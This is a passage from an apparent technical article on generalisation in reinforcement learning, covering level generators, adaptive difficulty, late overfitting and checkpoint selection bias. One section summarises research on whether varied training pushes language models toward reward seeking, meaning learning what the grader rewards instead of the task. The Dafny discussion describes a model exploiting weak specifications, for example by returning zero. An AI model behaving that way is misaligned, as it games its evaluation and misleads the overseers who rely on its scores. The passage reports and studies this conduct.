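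Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores with more levels to natural variation in the levels' difficulty. An agent can learn a skill on an easy level that helps it complete a hard one. They later found that training scores also rose with the number of levels, past a certain threshold, in many of the Procgen games. The explanation is plausible, but these experiments changed only the number of levels. A test would keep that number fixed and remove the easy levels.

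Training on more varied levels also takes longer to show its full benefit. The agent with unlimited levels was still improving after two billion steps, and its score levelled off at about 20 only after roughly six billion. Comparing agents by training reward alone can therefore be misleading. At two billion steps, the agent with 1,600 levels had a training reward almost four points lower than the agent with 100 levels, but it scored four times as much on new levels.

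### When variety stops learning

If every scenario is new and most are hard, an untrained policy may never succeed and so have no success to reinforce. Justesen and colleagues observed this in Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, in which the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal. Their level generators had a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, and in Frogs a higher setting produced larger levels with more deadly hazards. When every training level had difficulty 1, the agent learned nothing in 40 million steps. A player that moved at random won about 1% of medium levels and none of the hardest.

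The researchers then started training at difficulty 0, raising the difficulty by 0.01 after each win and lowering it by 0.01 after each loss. The agent trained this way won 57% of the hardest test levels.

The rule has a side effect on the training log. If p is the agent's current probability of winning, the expected change in difficulty after an episode is

0.01 · p − 0.01 · (1 − p) = 0.01 · (2p − 1)

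which is zero when p is one half. Unless the difficulty reaches its upper or lower limit, it therefore settles where the agent wins about half its games, and progress shows up in the difficulty setting instead of the win rate. An agent that wins nearly all of its first, easiest games will show an early peak in its win rate for this reason alone.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had a similar problem with a simulated kicking task. Too much variation at the start prevented learning, and they solved this by gradually widening the range of starting conditions. For the car, this could mean training with up to two other vehicles, then up to five, then up to 20, so that quiet junctions still appear throughout training. Under Justesen's rule, the easy levels disappear as the difficulty rises, which makes the agent more likely to forget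 them.

Starting with easy levels isn't always better. The next table compares agents that trained only on the hardest generated levels with agents whose difficulty adapted. "Human-made" is the average over five human-designed levels. Training lasted 100 million steps for Zelda, 60 million for Boulderdash and 40 million for the other two games.

| Game | Test levels | Highest possible score | Trained on hardest levels | Trained with adaptive difficulty |
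|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | Generated, hardest | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Frogs | Human-made | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Zelda | Generated, hardest | 6.87 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Zelda | Human-made | 8.40 | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| Solarfox | Generated, hardest | 51.83 | 32.43 | 21.40 |
| Solarfox | Human-made | 46.00 | 28.39 | 17.30 |
| Boulderdash | Generated, hardest | 29.80 | 8.32 | 4.86 |
| Boulderdash | Human-made | 50.00 | 6.97 | 1.77 |

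Adaptive difficulty let agents succeed at Frogs, where they otherwise failed, and made a small difference in Zelda, but in Solarfox and Boulderdash agents did better when they faced the hardest levels from the start. In both of those games an agent can collect points without winning, so it gets useful feedback even on levels it loses. The adaptive agents also never reached the hardest levels in training. In Boulderdash, the adaptive agent stopped winning once the difficulty reached about 0.2, so it spent the whole run on easy levels, which produced its high training score. The Solarfox comparison is weak because it rests on three adaptive runs and a single run at full difficulty.

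An agent sometimes fails to learn from varied scenarios because of its network or algorithm. On the full range of Procgen levels, a small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train, while larger networks learned faster and generalised better. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, learned almost nothing with its usual settings. The researchers suspected that the variety of levels made the updates too noisy, and learning improved greatly when they averaged the updates from eight parallel workers. So if reward stays flat under fresh sampling, a larger network or larger batches may be worth trying before reducing the variety of scenarios.

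Both remedies and the longer training need more computation. Training on a single Procgen game for 200 million steps took about 24 GPU hours and 60 CPU hours. MetaDrive reduces computation by sacrificing realistic graphics, so it can simulate up to 300 steps a second on a standard PC.

### Overfitting to the generator

Sampling new scenarios protects a policy from overfitting to individual scenarios, but the policy can still overfit to the generator. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the distribution of generated levels. Their Frogs agent won more than half of the hardest generated levels and none of the five human-made ones, although they judged the two sets comparable in difficulty. Their adaptive Zelda agent got about two-thirds of the possible score on generated levels and less than a third on human-made ones.

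In Solarfox, by contrast, the agent trained at full difficulty got a little over 60% of the possible score on both kinds of level. The researchers conclude that success on human-made levels depends heavily on the generator's design.

Another of their Zelda results suggests that a few relevant scenarios can be worth more than a huge number of less relevant ones. They trained one agent on just four of the human-made levels and tested it on the fifth. These are the scores after 60 million steps:

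| Training levels | Fifth human-made level | Generated levels, hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Four human-made levels | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, adaptive difficulty | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| Generated, hardest only | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| None (random moves) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On each kind of level, the best score came from an agent trained on that kind. Training on four human-made levels was more useful for the fifth than training on generated levels, even though the generator could produce between 10^8 and 10^24 different levels per game, depending on the difficulty. However, a single test level is weak evidence, and none of the agents did well on it. The highest possible score there was 8.

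CoinRun's coin is the clearest example of a pattern that generating more levels could not break, because the coin lay at the far right of every level. A pattern can also affect what a model learns without holding every time. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with newly generated questions at every update, so memorising answers didn't help. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

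They then measured how far a wrong suggestion could shift the model's answers towards it on a fixed set of 512 questions. The covariance formula closely matched the changes measured during training. The share of suggestions that are right is a setting of the generator, like the number of cars at a junction. If suggestions are usually right, agreeing with them correlates with reward, even though agreement itself is not rewarded.

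The scenarios also have to vary in the features that matter for the task. If 90% of the car's generated junctions are empty, only 1,000 of 10,000 episodes give it a chance to learn to give way, however much the buildings and road surfaces differ. Varying the buildings stops the car from using them as clues, but it can't replace practice with traffic.

Some ways of varying appearance take less work than generating new scenarios. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels, covering parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles improved test scores. Combining this with two other standard methods for reducing overfitting was only slightly better than using any one of the three, which they take as a sign that all three address much the same problem. None of the methods adds new arrangements of obstacles.

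### Which general strategies win

A varied generator makes tricks for single scenarios unprofitable, but several broader strategies may still earn reward, and training doesn't necessarily find the best of them first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent had to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent's behaviour went through three phases:

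1. It moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It always headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

With each phase, the policy became more complex and its performance came closer to perfect play. An agent saved in the second phase would look fairly competent, because its habit earns reward in every episode with cheese in the corner and in some of the others. It reached the third phase because training continued and the cheese could be anywhere in two-thirds of the episodes.

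Researchers have begun to ask whether varied training could favour an unwanted general strategy in language models. Instead of learning to do each task, a model could learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that. This strategy, called reward seeking, can work in almost any training environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for which traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

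With a fixed training budget, adding environments reduces how much practice a model gets with tricks that work in only one of them. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, split evenly across environments. It can practise such a trick in up to 1,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only up to ten if there are 1,000. It can practise a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000 episodes in either case. This is true whether the general strategy is careful reasoning or guessing what the grader will reward.

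An earlier post from Apollo Research, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy model of this competition. It sorts a model's responses into those that reason about the reward and those that just do the task, and resembles a standard equation from the study of evolution:

dx/dt = x · (1 − x) · (s_R − s_L)

Here x is the share of reward-seeking responses, s_R is their success rate and s_L is the success rate of the other responses. If reward seeking succeeds more often than the other responses, its share grows. The toy model also assumes that both success rates improve with practice, at different speeds, and that learning in one environment partly carries over to others.

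With a single environment, reward seeking can become dominant in two ways. It can start with a higher success rate and stay ahead because the ordinary approach improves too slowly, or it can start level and improve faster. With many environments, what is learned in each one helps learning in the others. Reward seeking then becomes dominant if it has an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log scale.

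The post acknowledges that its result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the toy model, ordinary improvement at the task doesn't help reward-seeking responses at all, which is unrealistic, and each response must be entirely one type or the other. One reader pointed out that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill, so it can't show when reward seeking would take too much effort to learn. Another doubted that thinking about reward makes good strategies easier to find, since task-specific goals might lead to better ones. Varied training should also strengthen ordinary abilities such as arithmetic, which is useful across many environments but isn't reward seeking. The toy model's result depends on whether reward seeking or these abilities have the advantage, which it assumes rather than derives.

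Experiments on real models give mixed evidence about whether reinforcement learning encourages reward seeking. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Later versions favoured the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect.

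The two models had different training, so the second result doesn't refute the first. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because both compare a model with earlier or later versions of itself, not with one trained on fewer environments. *Physics of RL* outlines a more direct test. Researchers would give a language model a measured tendency to reason about reward, then train copies of it on different numbers of environments. They could then see whether a weaker tendency is enough to become dominant when there are more environments.

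## When continued training helps and when it harms

Engineers can choose the number of updates and the number of scenarios separately. Once the simulated car has learned its ten junctions, they can keep training it on those ten or switch to new ones. Both extend training, but they affect performance at unseen junctions differently.

### More practice on old scenarios or on new ones

On a fixed pool, each update tries to raise the average reward on that pool. By the definition of the generalisation gap,

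J_train(π) = J_held-out(π) + gap(π)

so the pool's average can rise because the policy gets better at all junctions or because the gap widens. Early in training, most of what the car learns, such as when to brake, helps everywhere. Once it crosses the ten junctions almost every time, much of what it can still gain is specific to them.

With fresh sampling, each update targets J(π) itself, so longer training gives no lasting advantage to memorising a junction. Training can still go wrong if the updates are unstable or the network loses plasticity, and the car can overfit to the generator.

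A fixed pool can also run out of things to teach because, as noted earlier, many RLVR algorithms learn nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives response i in a group the advantage

A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of eight responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

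| Success probability p | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.2% |
| 0.90 | 57.0% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% |

New problems of suitable difficulty bring back the mixed groups. Some models keep improving after they have mastered their pool, even though more passes through it don't bring those groups back.

### A model that trained on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single mathematics problem. The task is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, when pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could do almost all of the problem before training. In 128 attempts at that stage, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is more accurate than the dataset's official answer of 12.8.

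Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight responses to each copy, or 1,024 attempts. The researchers also trained one model on a single geometry problem, another on both problems, and a third on 1,209 problems that included both. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the checkpoint with the best average over six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
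|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind-pressure problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Accuracy on the single training problem levelled off near 100% before step 100 in both one-problem runs, but the benchmark scores kept rising. The benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind-pressure problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. They chose the end points because those checkpoints scored best on the same benchmarks, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

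Overfitting became visible only after about 1,400 steps with the wind-pressure problem and 1,800 with the geometry problem. By then the model had made well over a million attempts at its single training problem. At step 1,860, its response to the wind-pressure problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, but its responses to test problems were still readable, and it solved 74% of MATH500.

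In the run with 1,209 problems, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test scores did not improve significantly after about step 1,000. The best average test score came at step 1,560. The models trained on one problem improved late in training, which brought them level with the larger run but not clearly past it.

### Why the test score kept rising

Wang and colleagues attribute the late gains partly to an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the model for varying its output. The bonus makes the model try new ways of solving the problem, which occasionally fail. If one response in a group of eight is wrong, its advantage is about −2.6, while each correct response gets about +0.4. Even at 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups in a training step would contain a mistake, so the model still has something to learn from.

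The researchers suggest that the model keeps trying different styles of reasoning, and that the reward on the training problem discourages those that lead to a wrong answer. Without the entropy bonus, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied responses added another 0.8. These results support the role of exploration, but the researchers present their full explanation as a conjecture.

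They also ruled out a close link with grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then suddenly generalises much later. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but here the best MATH500 score was almost the same without weight decay (71.8%) as with it (71.4%).

The pretrained model matters more than the single problem, which can teach it almost no new mathematics. Much of the early gain came from learning to format answers correctly. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the checking program could read, right or wrong, the six-benchmark average rose from 17.6% to 29.2%. This 11.6-point gain is two-thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the wind-pressure problem.

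Formatting doesn't explain the late gains as easily, because the model had already learned the format by step 60, when 97% of its MATH500 responses had a boxed answer. That share was slightly lower at step 1,860. A larger language model that ignored the box judged 70.6% of responses correct at step 60 and 74.6% at step 1,860, a modest gain of 20 problems out of 500.

Other models did not benefit for as long. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance began to fall before step 200 in almost every setup. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or 16. In the overtraining study described earlier, a larger model from the same Qwen2.5-Math family barely improved on problems outside its training set during 15 extra passes through that set.

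A perfect training score doesn't prove that learning has finished, particularly when a pretrained model has abilities it doesn't yet use reliably. A driving policy that starts from random weights has no such abilities to draw on, so training it at one junction for another million episodes is unlikely to teach it to handle roundabouts.

### Runs in which longer training hurt

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives detailed figures for a late decline on a fixed pool of problems. The code-writing model described earlier had 7 billion parameters and wrote Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. It trained on 618 problems and was validated on 265 others. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and code that only compiled earned 0.1.

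| | Training reward | Validation reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.022 | – |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.013 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.212 |

Between steps 430 and 500, training reward rose by 0.157 while validation reward fell by 0.042. In the equation above, the whole rise in training reward came from a wider gap. The fall in validation reward amounts to only about 11 of the 265 problems, so some of it may be chance.

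The peak of 0.581 also overstates the model's ability to write verified programs. Some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them. One required only a non-negative result, so returning zero earned full reward. Others contained a helper function that computed the answer. Since the validation problems had the same flaws, validation reward could rise as the model learned to exploit them.

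The thesis also reports a second run, with many of the flawed tasks removed, that declined differently. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090. Overfitting can't explain a fall on both sets, so this looks more like damage to the policy. Stopping at step 120 would have avoided it.

Wu and colleagues saw late declines in all three of their training programmes for the code-repairing model. Each programme reused 40 repositories, with 1–5 altered code blocks in the easy programme and 30–34 in the hard one. The mixed programme spent 144 steps on easy versions, 100 on medium and 72 on hard ones before reaching its selected checkpoint. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks solved, including real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark.

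| Programme | Selected step | With more training | One-bug tasks | Ten-bug tasks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 13.6 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| Easy only | 150 | Held-out score declined | 50.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Hard only | 400 | Held-out score dropped sharply | 22.7 | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| Mixed | 316 | Held-out score declined | 72.7 | 18.2 | 33.0 |

Performance under the easy programme was already declining during a 50-step extension. The mixed programme moved on to harder versions of the same repositories and ended up better than the easy one, even at one-bug tasks. This suggests that new bugs were more useful than further practice on the old ones.

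The mixed programme also began with many more examples of successful repairs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But those examples can't account for all of its advantage, because before reinforcement learning the same model solved 50.0% of the one-bug tasks and none of the ten-bug tasks. The mixed programme's held-out score eventually fell too, so harder bugs didn't prevent overfitting indefinitely.

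### Better in one environment, worse in others

A held-out score can keep rising while the policy loses skills that the held-out set doesn't test. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in the others. The four environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory).

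The table gives success rates in per cent after 150 steps, averaged over the last four checkpoints. The second column shows the gain in the training environment.

| Training environment | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
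| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. When training started from a different version of the model, four of six scores fell and two rose slightly. The model could already do some of these tasks before training, so it lost existing skill. The earlier study by Xi and colleagues found small average gains in other environments, so specialised training doesn't always have this effect.

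Longer training had mixed effects. Doubling the Sokoban run to 300 steps raised the gain in Sokoban from 35.7 to 68.4 points. Success fell from 20.0% to 17.5% in ALFWorld and from 13.0% to 9.7% in SciWorld, but rose from 34.0% to 36.9% in WebShop. Across all the extended runs, six of eight scores in unfamiliar environments fell.

Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the model's observations in about half of the training episodes. This raised the combined score in unfamiliar environments in all six runs and had little effect on the gain in the training environment. After training on WebShop, for example, the success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them. The details probably made it harder for the model to rely on patterns specific to the training environment.

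A warm-up on example episodes from WebShop and two other environments also helped the model keep its WebShop skill. Training on Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The warm-up didn't include Sokoban, though, and the warmed-up model lost more of its Sokoban skill than the model without a warm-up when trained on other environments.

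### New problems for a model that had stopped improving

If a model stops improving on its old problems, training it on new ones may show whether it has reached its limit or has only learned all it can from the old ones. *RLVE* tested this on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose developers had trained it on about 136,000 problems for over 20,000 GPU-hours, until its performance levelled off.

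| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
| 400 new adaptive environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 points |

The new environments brought over 20 times the gain per GPU-hour. Each environment is a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answer. The environments weren't designed to resemble the benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and logic.

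Adaptive difficulty keeps these problems informative by adding harder levels as the model improves. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at the easiest level, and the program adds a harder one only after the model gets at least 90% of answers right at the current hardest level. Once the range of levels reaches a set width, the program also drops the easiest level each time it adds a new one.

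Dropping easy levels could make a model forget them, but the designers made each easier problem either part of a harder one or reducible to it. For example, a model that sorts 11 numbers still practises what it needs to sort ten.

In experiments without this adjustment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on sorting problems from only the two easiest levels. The share of prompts with mixed rewards eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. When the problems came evenly from levels 0 to 100, some prompts still had mixed rewards, but far fewer than with adaptive difficulty, and the model learned less. No single fixed range suits every environment. With 256 environments, the hardest level the models reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12.

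Increasing the number of training environments from one to four, 16 and then 256 also improved performance on 50 held-out environments for all four models tested. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from new kinds of problem and not just more of them.

The comparison with the original problems changed both the kinds of problem and how their difficulty was set, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also covers only one starting model. GPU-hours also leave out the work of creating new environments, and the researchers built all 400 by hand. They tried using language models to build them, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help.

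### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when a chosen score stops improving and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. How well it works depends on how well that score measures the policy's performance on its intended task.

Training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the first Dafny run, relying on it would mean choosing step 500 over step 430, although the later model did worse on validation problems. In the run with the wind-pressure problem, it would mean stopping by about step 100 and missing the later gain of 3.4 points.

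A validation score would have caught the declines in the Dafny and code-repair runs. It can still end training too soon if the score pauses before rising again. Suppose engineers test the car at regular intervals and get these success rates at held-out junctions:

0.40, 0.47, 0.47, 0.46, 0.52, 0.58

If the engineers stop after two tests without a new best score, they keep the car that scored 0.47. If they wait for three such tests, they continue and reach 0.58. This number of tests is called the patience. More patience takes more computing time, but it needn't produce a worse final policy if the engineers have saved the earlier checkpoints. Wu and colleagues trained their easy programme for 50 steps past its best validation score, then used the earlier checkpoint.

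Waiting longer before stopping doesn't help when the training pool is the limit, because early stopping can only choose among the policies that a run has produced. A team that stopped with ProRL-1.5B-v2 because its score had levelled off would have missed the 3.37 points that new environments added. A validation set also can't reveal losses in skills it doesn't test. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a team that watched only held-out Sokoban puzzles would have seen steady progress while the model got worse at household tasks.

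### Whether to continue, add scenarios or stop

The held-out score is the best guide to the next step, and training reward helps to explain why that score is changing.

| What the measurements show | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| The held-out score is still rising | Continue, even if training reward is flat |
| Training scenarios are nearly all solved and the held-out score has stopped rising | Add new scenarios or raise the difficulty |
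| Nearly all attempts fail | Add easier scenarios before spending more computing time |
| Training reward rises while the held-out score keeps falling | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add scenarios if possible or stop |
| The same policy gets worse on both training and held-out scenarios | Stop and look for unstable updates or other damage before resuming |
| The held-out score rises but other needed skills decline | Add scenarios that practise those skills, or stop while they are still good enough |

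Whether to continue training also depends on how easily a team can create new scenarios. The car's engineers have a junction generator, so they can add junctions as soon as progress slows and have little reason to keep training on the original ten. A team with 40 code repositories and no way to make more has to rely more on early stopping. If its model is pretrained and its validation score is flat but not falling, training for a limited time longer is worth trying, provided the team keeps the best checkpoint so far.

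## How to choose a checkpoint without being misled again

Keeping the best checkpoint so far only helps if the team can tell which one it is. Training reward is the easiest measure to get, since it is already logged, but it can give no indication of which checkpoint is better. Held-out scores are better, but the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the checkpoint's true performance, so a careless choice can still mislead the team.

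### When training reward doesn't rank checkpoints

In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to balance on one leg while copying a range of poses. They used FastSAC, an online reinforcement learning algorithm based on SAC, and split 900 short reference motions into 720 for training, 90 for validation and 90 for testing. They trained the policy in one physics simulator and validated and tested it in another. An attempt succeeded only if the standing foot never hopped, the raised foot never touched down, and the robot stayed upright and close to the reference pose.

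The run lasted 400,000 iterations and produced hundreds of checkpoints. Training reward levelled off once the robot could follow the motions, and it was essentially uncorrelated with success in the second simulator. Validation success varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints.

To choose a policy for the real robot, the researchers ran every checkpoint ten times on each validation motion, with simulated sensor noise, and took the most successful one. It came from step 262,000 and was neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the highest reward. On the test motions, it succeeded in 89 of 90 attempts without noise and in 61.8% of attempts with noise.

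The reward probably failed to rank the checkpoints because it was less strict than the success test. It added up scores for following the reference motion and subtracted penalties for faults such as jerky movement, so a policy that made one small hop in every attempt would lose little reward but never succeed. The change of simulator may also have contributed, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. It also shows the pattern for only one run.

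Training statistics can still reveal large differences. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of the policy without some or all of the information about the robot's centre of mass. Their episode lengths in training levelled off at 382 and 416 steps out of 500, compared with 465–490 for all the other versions, and they also did worst on the test motions. But the reward was little help in choosing among checkpoints that had all learned to follow the motions.

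### The best of twenty noisy scores

Suppose 20 checkpoints of the simulated car all cross new junctions with probability 0.60, and engineers test each one in 100 independent episodes. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score therefore averages about

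0.60 + 1.87 × 0.049 ≈ 0.69

Because of selection bias, the engineers would expect a car that succeeds 69% of the time and get one that succeeds 60%. All 20 checkpoints are equally good, so the highest score is equally likely to come from any of them. In one run out of four it will come from the first five, and the curve will seem to show an early peak followed by a decline.

The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of episodes. The table gives the average best score when every checkpoint has a true success rate of 0.60.

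| Checkpoints compared | 100 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

These figures assume that each checkpoint gets its own random scenarios. In practice, researchers usually run all the checkpoints on the same set. If that set happens to contain many easy junctions, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect their order. If ρ is the correlation between the chance errors of any two checkpoints, the best score averages about

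0.60 + 1.87 × 0.049 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this is about 0.665 instead of 0.69. Sharing scenarios therefore makes the comparison fairer and reduces selection bias, but an easy set can still inflate the scores of all 20 cars.

Choosing by validation score is still worthwhile when the checkpoints' true success rates differ. Suppose these rates vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.049, as large as the chance error in each score, and each checkpoint is again tested on its own 100 episodes. The best observed score then averages about 0.73, and the true success rate of the checkpoint with that score averages about 0.66. Half of the apparent gain over 0.60 is therefore real, and testing the chosen checkpoint on new scenarios would give an estimate of the real gain.

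### Selected scores in published results

The household-robot benchmark *BiGym 2.0* compares the score of each run's best checkpoint, out of about 20, with the average score of its last five. Its methods include imitation learning, which copies human demonstrations without reward, so the gap between the two scores isn't unique to reinforcement learning. All figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

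| Method | Type of training | Nine tasks, best | Nine tasks, last five | Dishwasher, best | Dishwasher, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Imitation learning | 74.0 | 67.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | Imitation learning | 61.1 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 50.9 |
| CQN-AS | Online reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 59.0 | 50.3 | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| DEAS | Offline reinforcement learning from demonstrations | 54.4 | 40.8 | 97.0 | 27.2 |

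The nine-task average falls by 5 to 9 points for the first three methods, and luck could account for much of that. DEAS's late fall on the dishwasher task, described earlier, is far too large to be luck. A change in the training scenarios can't explain it either, because DEAS learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and never collects new episodes.

The dishwasher task also begins from the same state every time, so 100 episodes test one scenario 100 times. A small change in the policy could turn success into failure in nearly all the episodes. When coding agents wrote control programs for this task, every program scored either 0% or 100%.

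How you choose checkpoints can change which method looks better. On the task of moving one plate, ACT scores higher than Diffusion Policy when you compare their best checkpoints (70.0% to 67.3%), but lower when you compare the averages of their last five checkpoints (60.1% to 61.7%).

Verma encountered the problem in the search-tool project described earlier, which used online RLVR. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint answered 66.7% correctly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 55.6% when Verma used 500 questions. That difference equals four questions on a set of 36. The same checkpoint's score on a second dataset fell from 41.7% to 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints changed rank.

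Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations gave the same model overall scores of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Verma suspects differences in the question files, the program that extracts answers or the search tool, but hasn't found the cause.

Selection bias can also make the wrong candidate look best. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) compared two ways of using the A2C algorithm to train a policy to land a simulated spacecraft. One policy learned online in the game itself. The other needed no new episodes of the game because it learned inside a world model, a network trained on recorded human play to predict what the game will do next. For each policy, the researchers chose the best of 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes, then scored it on 100 new ones.

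| Training method | Average return, selection episodes | Average return, new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A2C inside a world model | 217.5 | 189.5 |
| A2C online in the game | 193.0 | 183.7 |

The world-model policy's lead shrank from 24.5 points to 5.9 (95% confidence interval −23.6 to +32.2). Earlier versions of the paper reported that this policy won, but the researchers withdrew that claim. Rare disasters probably made its score less reliable. The policy had two very bad landings in the selection episodes and five in the new ones, the worst with a return of −420. That landing alone lowered the average by about six points.

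The same study shows that a rule for choosing checkpoints can itself look good by chance. Smolyanskiy and Shock wanted a measure that would show when a planner using the world model was about to fail, without having to play the game. They screened 108 candidates on 17 training runs. The most promising one's correlation with the planner's results had an absolute value of 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. They concluded that the planner has to be tested in the game.

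Published comparisons sometimes mix scores picked as the best of several with other kinds of scores. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models online with DARS, which adds reward for intermediate progress. On competition mathematics, they scored three checkpoints per method on the same problems. Adding DARS to another method, ARPO, raised the best of the three scores from 62.9% to 64.2% but lowered the average from 62.0% to 61.6%. Each score could vary by about five points by chance, so neither difference means much.

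The main results on ALFWorld's household tasks give success on unseen games, while a separate comparison of settings gives each run's peak, chosen by validation score. Reducing the credit for work that depends on an uncorrected mistake raised the success of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 86.0% to 92.0% in the main evaluation, but only from 90.2% to 91.4% in the comparison of peaks. Comparing peaks can hide how well each run performs afterwards. However, the two experiments also used different training recipes, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the discrepancy comes from checkpoint selection.

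### Why more scenarios usually beat more repeats

A test average has two sources of chance error. The test set may contain unusually easy or hard scenarios, and the policy may be lucky or unlucky in its attempts at each one. With n scenarios and m repeats of each, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the policy's expected score across scenarios, and σ_w² is the variance between repeats of the same scenario, averaged over scenarios. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the second.

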